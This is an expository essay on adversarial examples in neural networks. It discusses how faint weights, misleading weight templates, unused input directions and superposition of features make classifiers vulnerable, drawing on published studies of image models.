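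Strictly speaking, the set of images to which an ordinary network gives a probability above 90% has full dimension, because the network also gives more than 90% to slightly altered versions of each image. The set for the half-noise classifier has full dimension too, and that classifier has no adversarial examples, so full dimension can't be enough to cause them.

Salvatore and colleagues also model the set as an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. An attack that stays within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel covers a squared distance of at most 3. The model therefore explains why the set gets closer as its dimension rises, but not why such a small attack can reach it.

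### Telling the accounts apart

Overfitting, weak evidence and unused directions lead to different predictions, at least for simple linear units:

| Source of the vulnerability | More training data of the same kind | Smaller initial weights | The same attack on a network trained on other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting along low-variance directions | Helps | Little effect | Should rarely work |
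| Useful weak evidence | No help | Little effect | Should often work |
| Unused directions | No help | Helps | Should rarely work |

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that attacks made for one network often work on others, even those trained on different data. This favours the explanation that the weights rely on weak evidence. In the task Tsipras and colleagues studied, every accurate classifier relies on the same weak inputs, so the same change fools them all. The other explanation is that random starting weights are left over in unused directions, but there is no reason to expect two networks with different starting weights to share those leftovers.

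Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of the initial weights on digits confined to a 32-dimensional subspace of the original 784 dimensions. When they made the first layer's initial weights smaller, attacks in the unused directions needed larger changes, as did attacks that could go in any direction. Attacks confined to the 32 dimensions of the data were almost as easy as before. Leftover initial weights therefore explain only part of these networks' vulnerability.

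Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data instead. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it in almost the same way as the original. This kept the features that the robust network used and made the others uninformative. A network trained on the new images without adversarial training was accurate and also fairly robust. The unused-directions account doesn't predict this, since the training method hadn't changed.

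The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether adversarial changes carry real evidence. The researchers chose a new class at random for each training image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that class, and relabelled it to match. A person might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat" for no apparent reason. A new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary test images with the correct labels. It should have learned nothing useful from the changes if they had followed directions that are useless on real images.

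Part of this success could also come from faint traces of robust features in the changes, such as a hint of a cat's outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

A second version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. Ilyas and colleagues gave all the images in each class the label of one fixed other class, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat". The visible features of a dog then predict the wrong answer on the test set, so a network that learns them should do worse. The networks trained on these labels still did well on ordinary test images. In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues note that this result also rules out his mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one, because an attack on the mixture would reverse only the useless part.

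*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are useful in general. Some adversarial examples also don't depend on them. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing about real images, as one would expect if the change followed a useless direction. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but argue that as long as useful non-robust features exist, networks will remain vulnerable unless training discourages them from using those features.

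## Why can readable weights mispredict what a unit does?

People who read a unit's weights tend to see a template in them, infer that the unit fires when the template is present, and then infer that the template is present whenever the unit fires. This reasoning looks sound for the three-pixel unit with weights −1, 2 and −1, whose template is a bright pixel between two dark ones.

Reading the weights as a template already fails for a unit with three inputs. If the pixels are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the output is 0.3, so the unit fires although neither neighbour is dark. A unit that fires whenever its template is present can also fire when the template is absent, and a linear unit can fire on inputs that look very different from the template. Every input on the plane w·x = c gives the same output, so with three inputs the picture can change in two independent directions without changing the output,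 and with 10,000 inputs it can change in 9,999.

### A cross and 9,900 faint weights

Suppose a unit receives a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from −1 (black) through 0 (mid-grey) to 1 (white). A hundred of its weights are 0.07, and they form a small cross when the weights are displayed as an image. Of the other 9,900 weights, half are 0.007 and half are −0.007, with no visible pattern. The bias is −3.5, so the unit fires when the weighted sum of the pixels exceeds 3.5.

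A white cross on a mid-grey background gives 100 × 0.07 = 7, and the unit fires, as anyone who had seen the weights would predict. Now remove the cross, leave its 100 pixels at mid-grey, and move each of the other pixels by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign. The weighted sum is

$$9{,}900 \times 0.007 \times 0.1 = 6.93$$

The unit fires almost as strongly as before, although the picture contains no cross. A change of 0.1 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, so a viewer sees a grey square with a slight grain. A change just over half that size would be enough to make the unit fire.

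The same grain can also keep the unit from firing. If the cross is present and all the faint inputs move by 0.1 the other way, the sum is 7 − 6.93 = 0.07. So the presence of the cross doesn't guarantee that the unit fires either, because the background can interfere.

The background pixels rarely interfere on ordinary pictures. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their contributions typically add up to about 0.35, a tenth of what the unit needs to fire, so tests on such pictures would support the reading of the unit's weights.

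The reading works on everyday pictures because the faint weights have mixed signs. If all 9,900 were positive, brightening the whole background by 0.1 would add 6.93 to the unit's weighted sum, and an ordinary change in lighting can do that. The unit would then mostly detect brightness, even though the cross would be as easy to see in its weights as before, so the reading would fail on everyday pictures too.

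### What a picture of the weights hides

The absolute values of the faint weights add up to 69.3, which is 91% of the whole unit's total of 76.3. This total, ‖w‖₁, sets the largest response under a max-norm budget. Someone looking at the weights would still see little besides a cross.

The colour scale is part of the reason, because it makes small weights hard to see. Plots commonly show the largest weight as white, its negative as black and zero as mid-grey. Each faint weight then lies a tenth of the way from grey to white or black, so the background looks blank or slightly noisy. If the unit also had a single stray weight of 0.7, the cross's weights would reach only a tenth of the scale, and the faint weights would differ from grey by about one brightness step.

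A list of the largest weights hides even more. The top 100 entries are all part of the cross, and a reader can't tell whether the 9,900 weights below them are 0.007 or zero. How much of the unit the cross accounts for depends on how one counts:

| What one counts | The cross (100 weights) | The faint weights (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Places in a list of the 100 largest weights | 100% | 0% |
| Sum of squares, which matters under a Euclidean limit | 50% | 50% |
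| Sum of absolute values, which matters under a max-norm limit | 9% | 91% |
| Number of weights | 1% | 99% |

The classifier that Tsipras and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s also puts weight on many weak inputs. They report that the absolute values of its weights add up to 41.1. Changes of 0.2 per pixel can therefore shift its output by as much as 8.2, and such changes reduced its accuracy on test digits from 92% to 15%. The sum was 13.7 for the adversarially trained version, which ignored the weakly correlated pixels. The paper doesn't divide the 41.1 between strong and weak pixels, so it doesn't show whether the 91% in the cross example is typical.

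The disagreement over the weights of the 3-versus-7 classifier also arises partly because the two sides describe different pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues printed one picture of the weights and, beside it, one of only the weights' signs. They were referring to the picture of signs when they said people would not recognise the pattern. Tanay and Griffin, who saw an average 3 minus an average 7, reproduced the picture of the weights. They measure changes by Euclidean length, so their picture of the weights also shows the attack.

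So the two groups were judging different pictures, and both could be right. A sign map shows a pixel with a negligible weight as boldly as one in the middle of a pen stroke. The cross unit's white cross would be much harder to spot in a sign map because black-and-white static would surround it.

Tanay and Griffin's reading also predicts how to fool the classifier. If the weights are an average 3 minus an average 7, adding a faint 3 to a picture of a 7 and subtracting a faint 7 should push the classifier's answer towards 3. They found it "hardly surprising" that this works, and doubted that it helps explain why invisible changes fool deep networks. In this case the template is a fair guide to the attack, at least when the Euclidean size of the change is limited.

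Readability got worse when they weakened the penalty on large weights. At first, the weights of their support vector machines resembled the difference between the average digits, but once the machines overfitted, the weights took on what the researchers call a "random noise aspect". *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) repeats the experiment for every pair of digits, with 81 penalty settings per pair, and again describes the weights at the weakest settings as hard to interpret. Such weights are less misleading than the cross, because a person who finds no template knows that they haven't understood the unit.

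### Weights that natural data never test

Weights along directions that natural images don't use have no effect on a unit's output for those images, so two units can have different weights and still behave identically on every natural image. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, a and b, and b is zero in every natural image. Units with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) then give the same output on all natural images. A person who reads the weights (1, 5) would say that the unit responds mainly to b, but b never affects its output on natural images.

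Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, did this deliberately to a classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s. They took its weights w and looked for the direction u, of length 1, in which the training digits vary least. They expected this direction to lie in the outer pixels, which never contain ink. Then they replaced the weights with

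$$w' = w + k\,u$$

and increased k from 0 to 100 over a series of five classifiers. All five got 2.0% of the test digits wrong. But as k grew, smaller and smaller changes along u were enough to turn a confident "3" into an equally confident "7".

At large k, the difference would almost certainly have been visible in the weights. If u is spread evenly over 100 outer pixels, each of its entries is about 0.1, so with k at 100 each of those weights changes by about 10. The classifier was typically 95% confident, which corresponds to a score of about 3, so its original weights were probably far smaller than 10. On the usual colour scale, the outer pixels would be black and white, and the digit template would fade to grey.

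A viewer would then conclude that the unit responds to the edge of the picture. That conclusion is wrong for every natural digit, but it correctly identifies the weakness. At k = 1, the change would be 0.1 per pixel, which a viewer could easily dismiss as noise.

Tanay and Griffin accidentally produced an extreme case in 2016 when they rescaled the digits to have the same variance in every direction in which they varied, including some where the only variation was rounding error. The resulting classifier got only 1.5% of test digits wrong. In the original pixels, a few weights in the top right corner were much larger than the rest, and a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the classifier's answer.

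Reading the weights can also reveal units that testing on data would miss. In another construction, Tanay and colleagues added one unit to each hidden layer of a digit network. These units only passed the brightness of the top left pixel through to the output, where a large weight added it to the score for the digit 0. That pixel is black in every natural digit, so the added units would never fire on a test set, and the new network gave exactly the same scores as the old one. A person reading the first layer's weights would easily notice a unit connected to a single corner pixel.

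A change to the weights is harder to find when it is spread over many inputs. Tanay and colleagues altered the first layer of a network that reads photographed house numbers, a table of 512 by 3,072 weights. They made the layer very sensitive to 32 directions in which the photographs hardly vary. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median change to a photograph needed to fool the network fell from a Euclidean length of 1.5 to 0.067.

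By a rough calculation, if the directions are spread evenly over pixels and units, the first of the 32 alterations changes each weight by only about 0.03. Someone looking at the 512 templates might notice some fine-grained noise. If they first rewrote the weights in terms of the directions in which natural images vary, the alteration would appear as 32 large numbers in one corner of the table. But that requires a collection of natural images, because those directions can't be determined from the weights alone.

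Their oddest example started from a layer that copies each image to its output unchanged. Its 3,072 by 3,072 weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They tilted this layer in up to 1,024 low-variance directions, with k set to 450. Ordinary photographs still came out almost unchanged, but a slightly altered photograph could come out as a completely different picture.

If we again assume even spreading, the first tilt changes every entry in the table by about 0.15, so the diagonal entries still stand out. A person reading the table would conclude that the layer copies its input, and would be right about every photograph in the dataset. But each output also has 3,072 small weights of about 0.15, which add up to 450. The layer extracts the hidden picture through what Goodfellow and colleagues called "accidental steganography", although here someone designed it.

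### Weights that cancel noise

Weights can also mislead a reader about natural data, even when every weight is useful. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains how this can happen when researchers train linear classifiers on brain recordings and then look at the weights to see which parts of the brain matter.

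In their simplest example, there are two sensors. One records the signal of interest plus some noise, such as a heartbeat, and the other records only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second sensor carries no signal, but the unit needs it to remove the noise. Because both weights are equally large, a reader would naturally conclude that both sensors carry the signal. If the second sensor picked up the noise at half strength, the best weights would be (1, −2), and the sensor with no signal would have the larger weight.

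The template also mispredicts the unit's behaviour when the first input is signal plus noise and the second is the noise alone. The weights (1, −1) show a template with the first input high and the second low. But if the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. Both are high, yet the unit subtracts the noise and outputs the signal, 1.

In a second example, which doesn't rely on perfect cancellation, the first sensor averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Their noise is correlated. On its own, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

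Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss tissue that is involved in it.

Their remedy is to convert the weights, which they call a filter, into a pattern that shows how strongly the signal appears in each input. For a single unit with output y, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_y^2}$$

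where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the output. Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between one input and the output. In the two-sensor example, if the signal and the noise are independent, x₂ has no covariance with the output, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct. Weights and pattern have the same shape if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings hardly ever meet the first of these conditions, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph don't either.

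Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw weights can be nonzero for sources that have no relevant signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* explains why it is needed with an example in which two brain connections both get a weight of 1, although one is pure noise.

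*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applies the argument to image networks, starting from the same two-input example. When the noise changes direction, the weights have to turn to stay perpendicular to it, but when the signal changes direction, the weights change only in size or sign. So in this example the noise determines the direction of the weights, and nobody can work out what the signal looks like from the weights alone.

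They then tested every unit in VGG-16, a large network that classifies photographs. For each unit, they took a candidate for the signal's direction, removed the corresponding part of the input, and measured how well the rest predicted the unit's output. If the candidate had captured the whole signal, the rest could not have predicted the output at all. The unit's own weights captured some of the signal in the first layer. In higher layers they did little better than random directions, while directions estimated from data did much better.

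The directions estimated from data had an advantage because Kindermans and colleagues had fitted them to do well on this measure. Random directions had no such advantage, yet the weights still did poorly against them. This suggests that in the higher layers of this network, a picture of a unit's weights is a poor guide to what activates the unit on natural photographs.

But the conversion doesn't always help. In another test, Kindermans and colleagues used each method to rank patches of a photograph by importance, replaced the top-ranked patches with their average colour, and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. The simple linear patterns did worse than the weights. The best method used separate patterns for inputs that switch a unit on and inputs that leave it off, since a ReLU discards everything below the threshold.

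Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that the warning goes too far because the misleading examples are special cases with a weak signal. They took five minutes of resting activity from 38 electrodes in a patient's brain and invented an experiment with two conditions. In one condition, they added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes, so they could check whether the classifiers gave large weights to electrodes without it.

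This happened when the signal was weak compared with the noise and stopped when it was strong. In most cases, an electrode without signal was unlikely to be among the ten with the largest weights. The weights also matched the true signal better when averaged over each electrode than at single moments. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one kind of classifier had an average score of 0.84 by electrode and 0.66 at single moments.

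But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda didn't vary how strongly the noise was correlated between electrodes, and that correlation affects how much a classifier gains by cancelling the noise. They also admit that it isn't easy to tell whether a real dataset is one of the favourable cases. Their result supports reading weights when the signal is strong, but a reader can't tell from the weights alone whether it is.

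### Natural data or any input?

In all of these examples, the full list of weights still gives the unit's output and the worst-case change exactly. People mispredict the unit when they summarize its 10,000 weights as "a cross".

We can measure how large that mistake is. Let t be the weights that a summary keeps, with zeros everywhere else, and let r = w − t be what it leaves out. On an input x, the summary's error is exactly r·x. If the bias absorbs the average error, the typical error on natural data and the largest additional error that an attacker can cause are

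$$\sqrt{r^\top \Sigma_x\, r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \lVert r \rVert_1$$

For the cross unit, the typical error is about 0.35, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can cause an error of 6.93. For the tilted 3-versus-7 classifier, suppose a summary keeps w and leaves out k·u. If the digits don't vary along u, the typical error is zero. But if u is spread evenly over 100 outer pixels and k is 100, an attacker with a budget of ε can cause an error of 1,000ε. A change of less than one brightness step per pixel would be enough to cancel a score of 3.

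A reading of a unit's weights can therefore predict its behavior very well on natural data but be useless for inputs chosen by an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same distinction about whole classifiers, which they compared to a Potemkin village, or false front, because they work on natural inputs but fail on improbable ones.

Haufe and colleagues' conversion gives a better reading of a unit's weights for natural data but a worse one for worst-case inputs. In the tilted classifier, the images have no variance along u, so $\Sigma_x u = 0$. The patterns for w and w + ku are therefore identical, and the conversion completely hides the weakness.

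The conversion also hides the faint weights in the cross unit. Suppose the 100 pixels of the cross always brighten and darken together, while each background pixel varies independently by the same amount. Each cross pixel then has 1,000 times the covariance with the output that a faint pixel has, although its weight is only ten times as large. The cross would therefore stand out more in the pattern than in the weights. The pattern would correctly show what usually makes the unit fire, but it would hide most of what an attacker could use.

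The kind of prediction someone needs depends on their purpose. A neuroscientist who wants to know where a signal appears in the brain needs the pattern. An engineer building a device for a paralysed patient mainly needs accurate output and may not need to interpret the weights at all. Someone asking why a classifier recognised an ordinary photograph is also asking about natural data, so a template tested on many photographs could be good enough.

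A buyer checking a classifier from an untrusted supplier needs a prediction that holds for any input. Tanay and colleagues warn that a supplier could deliver a model that meets the agreed test accuracy but has a hidden weakness. They also trained such a weakness into a modern image network by adding an invisible signal to as little as 0.1% of its training images. A template that explains every test image doesn't help this buyer, because the test images leave out what would expose the weakness. Nor does it help anyone who uses a unit as an alarm for something that another person is trying to hide.

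Many practical cases lie between these two. For example, dust on a scanner's glass might add specks to the margins of handwritten digits. Nobody chose the specks to match the weights, but they fall on pixels that were always blank in training. A few of them could change the strongly tilted classifier's answer. Testing on the old digits would not reveal this problem, but inspecting the weights might.

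To the extent that networks rely on useful non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, part of what a unit responds to on natural data may have no template that a person could recognise. The complete description of the unit would then be its list of weights, and better displays or statistics could not make that part of its response recognisable.

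## Do the same sums arise between features inside a network?

Most of the units so far take pixels as inputs, but deeper units take the outputs of other units. Researchers usually describe what those outputs carry in terms of features of the input, such as a curve, a dog's snout or French text. The usual model treats each feature as a direction. A layer of 512 units outputs 512 numbers, or one point in a 512-dimensional space, and the more strongly a feature is present, the further the point lies along that feature's direction. If several features are present, their contributions add up:

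$$h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3 + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the list of the layer's outputs, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, provide some support for this model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen", so gender and royalty seem to have their own directions.

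### More features than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and networks seem to need more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 words and word pieces from 4,096. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features are in superposition, and some of their directions must overlap.

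The overlap between two features is the inner product of their directions, $v_i \cdot v_j$. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A classical bound, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, limits how small the overlaps can be. For d features in m dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least

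$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

which is about 0.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Overlap does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two features share a single number, $h = a_1 - a_2$. This number is positive if only the first feature is present and negative if only the second is, so two ReLUs can recover both. The features cancel only when both are present, which happens in one input out of 10,000 if each appears independently in 1% of inputs.

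Three features fit in a plane in much the same way, with their directions 120° apart and an overlap of −0.5 between any two. When only one is active, with an activation of 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is the same as for an input with none of them.

### The interference sum

Suppose that a unit in the next layer reads feature j by measuring how far h lies along $v_j$. Substituting the sum for h gives

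$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is feature j's own activation. The rest is interference from the other active features, each of which adds its activation multiplied by its overlap with feature j.

For example, take a layer with 2,500 dimensions and 10,001 features. Random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. For simplicity, suppose that feature j overlaps with half of the others by exactly 0.02 and with the other half by −0.02. If a natural input fully activates 25 other features, their contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum of about 0.1. A bias of −0.3 followed by a ReLU removes this sum, while a fully active feature j still gives an output of around 0.7.

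Now suppose an attacker adds 0.01 to the activation of each of the 5,000 features with a positive overlap. The interference is 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1, so the unit responds as if feature j were fully active, although it is absent.

The same coordinated change works here, with overlaps in place of weights. As a function of the features, the unit has a weight of 1 on feature j and a weight of ±0.02 on each of the 10,000 others. An attacker who can move every other activation by up to ε in either direction can move the reading by ε times the sum of the absolute overlaps, or 200ε. Like the cross unit's weights, these have one obvious part and thousands of faint ones, so a person would probably conclude that the unit just reads feature j.

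As with pixels, the size of the effect depends partly on how the change is limited. The squares of all these weights add up to 5, so a change to the activations with a Euclidean length of ε can move the reading by at most $\sqrt{5}\,\varepsilon$, or about 2.2ε. With no overlap, the maximum would be ε. Superposition therefore makes this unit about twice as sensitive under a Euclidean limit, but about 200 times as sensitive under a max-norm limit.

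An attacker also controls only the pixels, and there may be no small change to them that moves 5,000 features in the right directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that the effect can build up from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer can cause more interference in the next.

### Small networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data in which each input is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$ as its reconstruction of $x$. If the features are never zero, the network keeps one per dimension and drops the rest. As the features become zero more often, it keeps more of them,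 in directions that overlap.

Each row of $W^{\top}W$ lists the weights that connect the original features to one rebuilt feature. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but superposition replaces the zeros with small positive and negative numbers. Gradient attacks worked poorly on the sparsest data, where the ReLUs were off 99% of the time, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly from these rows and used the most harmful one. They limited each attack to a tenth of the average input's Euclidean length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

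For rare features, superposition is the best solution even with unlimited data, so overfitting can't explain this result, and collecting more data would not remove the small weights. Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the inputs. They were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

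Gorton and Lewis went further and suggested that superposition could be the main cause. They trained 30 networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature appeared, from every input to 10% of inputs. They used a more conventional attack, which added a little noise and then took a single gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. One possible reason is that a feature in such a pair overlaps only with its opposite, so an attacker has almost no overlaps to combine.

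Making features rarer changes the data as well as the network, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should make the effect look smaller, because fewer ReLUs are on when fewer features are present. Their second experiment kept the data the same and used adversarial training instead. The resulting networks were harder to fool and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one, and an attack on the ordinary network activated many overlapping features at once.

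The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that an attack can easily overwrite, which leaves fewer features to pack. In a test with 100 features, 30 had large values and 70 had small ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 features with small values at all four levels of rarity, while ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels.

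The set-up nearly guarantees this result. The weak features never exceed 0.2, and the attacks, by a rough calculation, had a length of about 1, which is enough to erase or fake any of them. Elimadi also chose the four levels because they lie in the range where adversarial training drops more features. If the proposal is right, it weakens the case for superposition as a cause. A network that stops relying on weak features should be harder to fool even if it has room for all of them, so the fall in superposition could be a side effect.

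### Networks trained on photographs

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and is trained to rebuild each of the first network's activations from only a few of them. Gorton and Lewis assumed that rebuilding gets harder as superposition increases, so they used the reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. They compared ResNet18 classifiers adversarially trained on attacks of different sizes. For the same number of active features, the error was lower for the more robust classifiers.

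Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change in the classifiers that would lower the autoencoders' reconstruction error. But a robust classifier's activations may vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training the autoencoders, which removes only differences in average and scale.

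They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active in each image. In the classifier's last stage, the average was 126 for unaltered images, 128 after an FGSM attack and 351 after projected gradient descent. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features, as projected gradient descent did, but an attack that added real evidence for several classes could do so too.

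Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could test whether making a network more robust reduces superposition, but not whether reducing superposition makes it more robust.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that even the first of these effects can run the other way. They too used sparse autoencoders, but they counted "effective features" by how evenly the autoencoder's features share the total activation:

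$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is feature i's share. Four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes, but often reduced it on tasks with ten classes, by as much as 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

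Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, because if the hypothesis were true, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. The result clearly contradicts the rule that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that interference between features causes vulnerability. Features are forced to overlap only if they outnumber the dimensions, and a network could arrange additional features so that they hardly interfere with the ones that determine its answer. The two groups' measurements could both be right, since a robust network could be easier to rebuild and still spread its activation over more features. Neither group measured the overlaps themselves.

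### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task whose features are known, so they didn't have to estimate them. Each input is a list of numbers, each number counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has two linear layers, with fewer dimensions between them than there are classes. Anyone can recompute the right answer after an attack, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the network's new answer is wrong.

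Suppose there are four classes and two dimensions, with the class directions pointing north, east, south and west. Opposite directions overlap by −1, so the score for north is the evidence for north minus the evidence for south. An attacker now changes each number by 0.02:

| Class | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
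| East | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| South | 0.10 | −0.55 | 0.12 | −0.51 |
| West | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.08 | −0.54 |

North still has the most evidence, but the network's answer changes to east. With four dimensions, each score could equal the evidence for its class, and any attack that changed the network's answer would then change the right answer too.

Some overlaps don't create this weakness. With three classes 120° apart in a plane, each score equals 1.5 times the evidence for that class minus half the total evidence. This subtracts the same amount from every score, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score.

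For a Euclidean budget, the best attack from a source class s to a target class t is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ contains the first layer's weights, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the second layer's weights for the two classes. Each input moves in proportion to the overlap between its own class's direction and the difference $w_t - w_s$. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by projected gradient descent. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match ranged from 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions to 0.97 for six classes in two.

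When the Euclidean size of the perturbation is limited, the best attack on a linear network follows its weights whether or not the network uses superposition, so the match is less informative than it looks.

Their other tests are more informative about superposition. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes in directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any attack budget they tried. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

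The overlaps also explain when attacks transfer in this task. If two networks' arrangements of directions are rotated copies of each other, they have the same overlaps, so the same attacks work on both. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

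Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because networks trained on the same data have similar effective weights. In this experiment, the networks were all linear and solved the same task, but how similar they became depended on the correlations in the data.

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in vision transformers, a common type of image network, by adding a narrow layer just before the class scores. For example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also pushed it away from "horse" and towards "ship". They used the overlaps in the final layer to predict how strongly each attack would push towards every uninvolved class, and compared the predictions with the actual pushes. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

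Part of the higher figure comes from having only two dimensions. If the class directions were spread evenly around the plane, random pushes that happened to favour the target over the source would, by a rough calculation, give an average correlation of about 0.64.

They found a similar trend without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the activations mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Galloway and colleagues found that weight decay can make networks harder to fool. The two findings are compatible because the correlation describes which classes an attack disturbs, not how large the attack has to be.

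### A rival explanation or the same one?

The interference sum uses the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to pixels, so superposition is compatible with that part of the linearity explanation. Besides overfitting and weights that training never changes, superposition is another reason why a unit might have thousands of small weights that don't help it do its job. Stevinson and colleagues likewise describe their account as a refinement of the linearity explanation. In their view, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

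But superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. The linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had a single output and no hidden layer, so it had no features to pack together, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' attack fooled it almost every time. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. After reviewing these studies, Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

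The two explanations also require different kinds of linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation requires the network to be nearly linear from the pixels to the scores. The interference sum only requires the next layer to compute weighted sums of the current layer's outputs, which ordinary layers do exactly before they apply a ReLU. Szymkowiak and colleagues' finding that the linear prediction fails within about a grey level therefore counts against the first explanation much more than the second.

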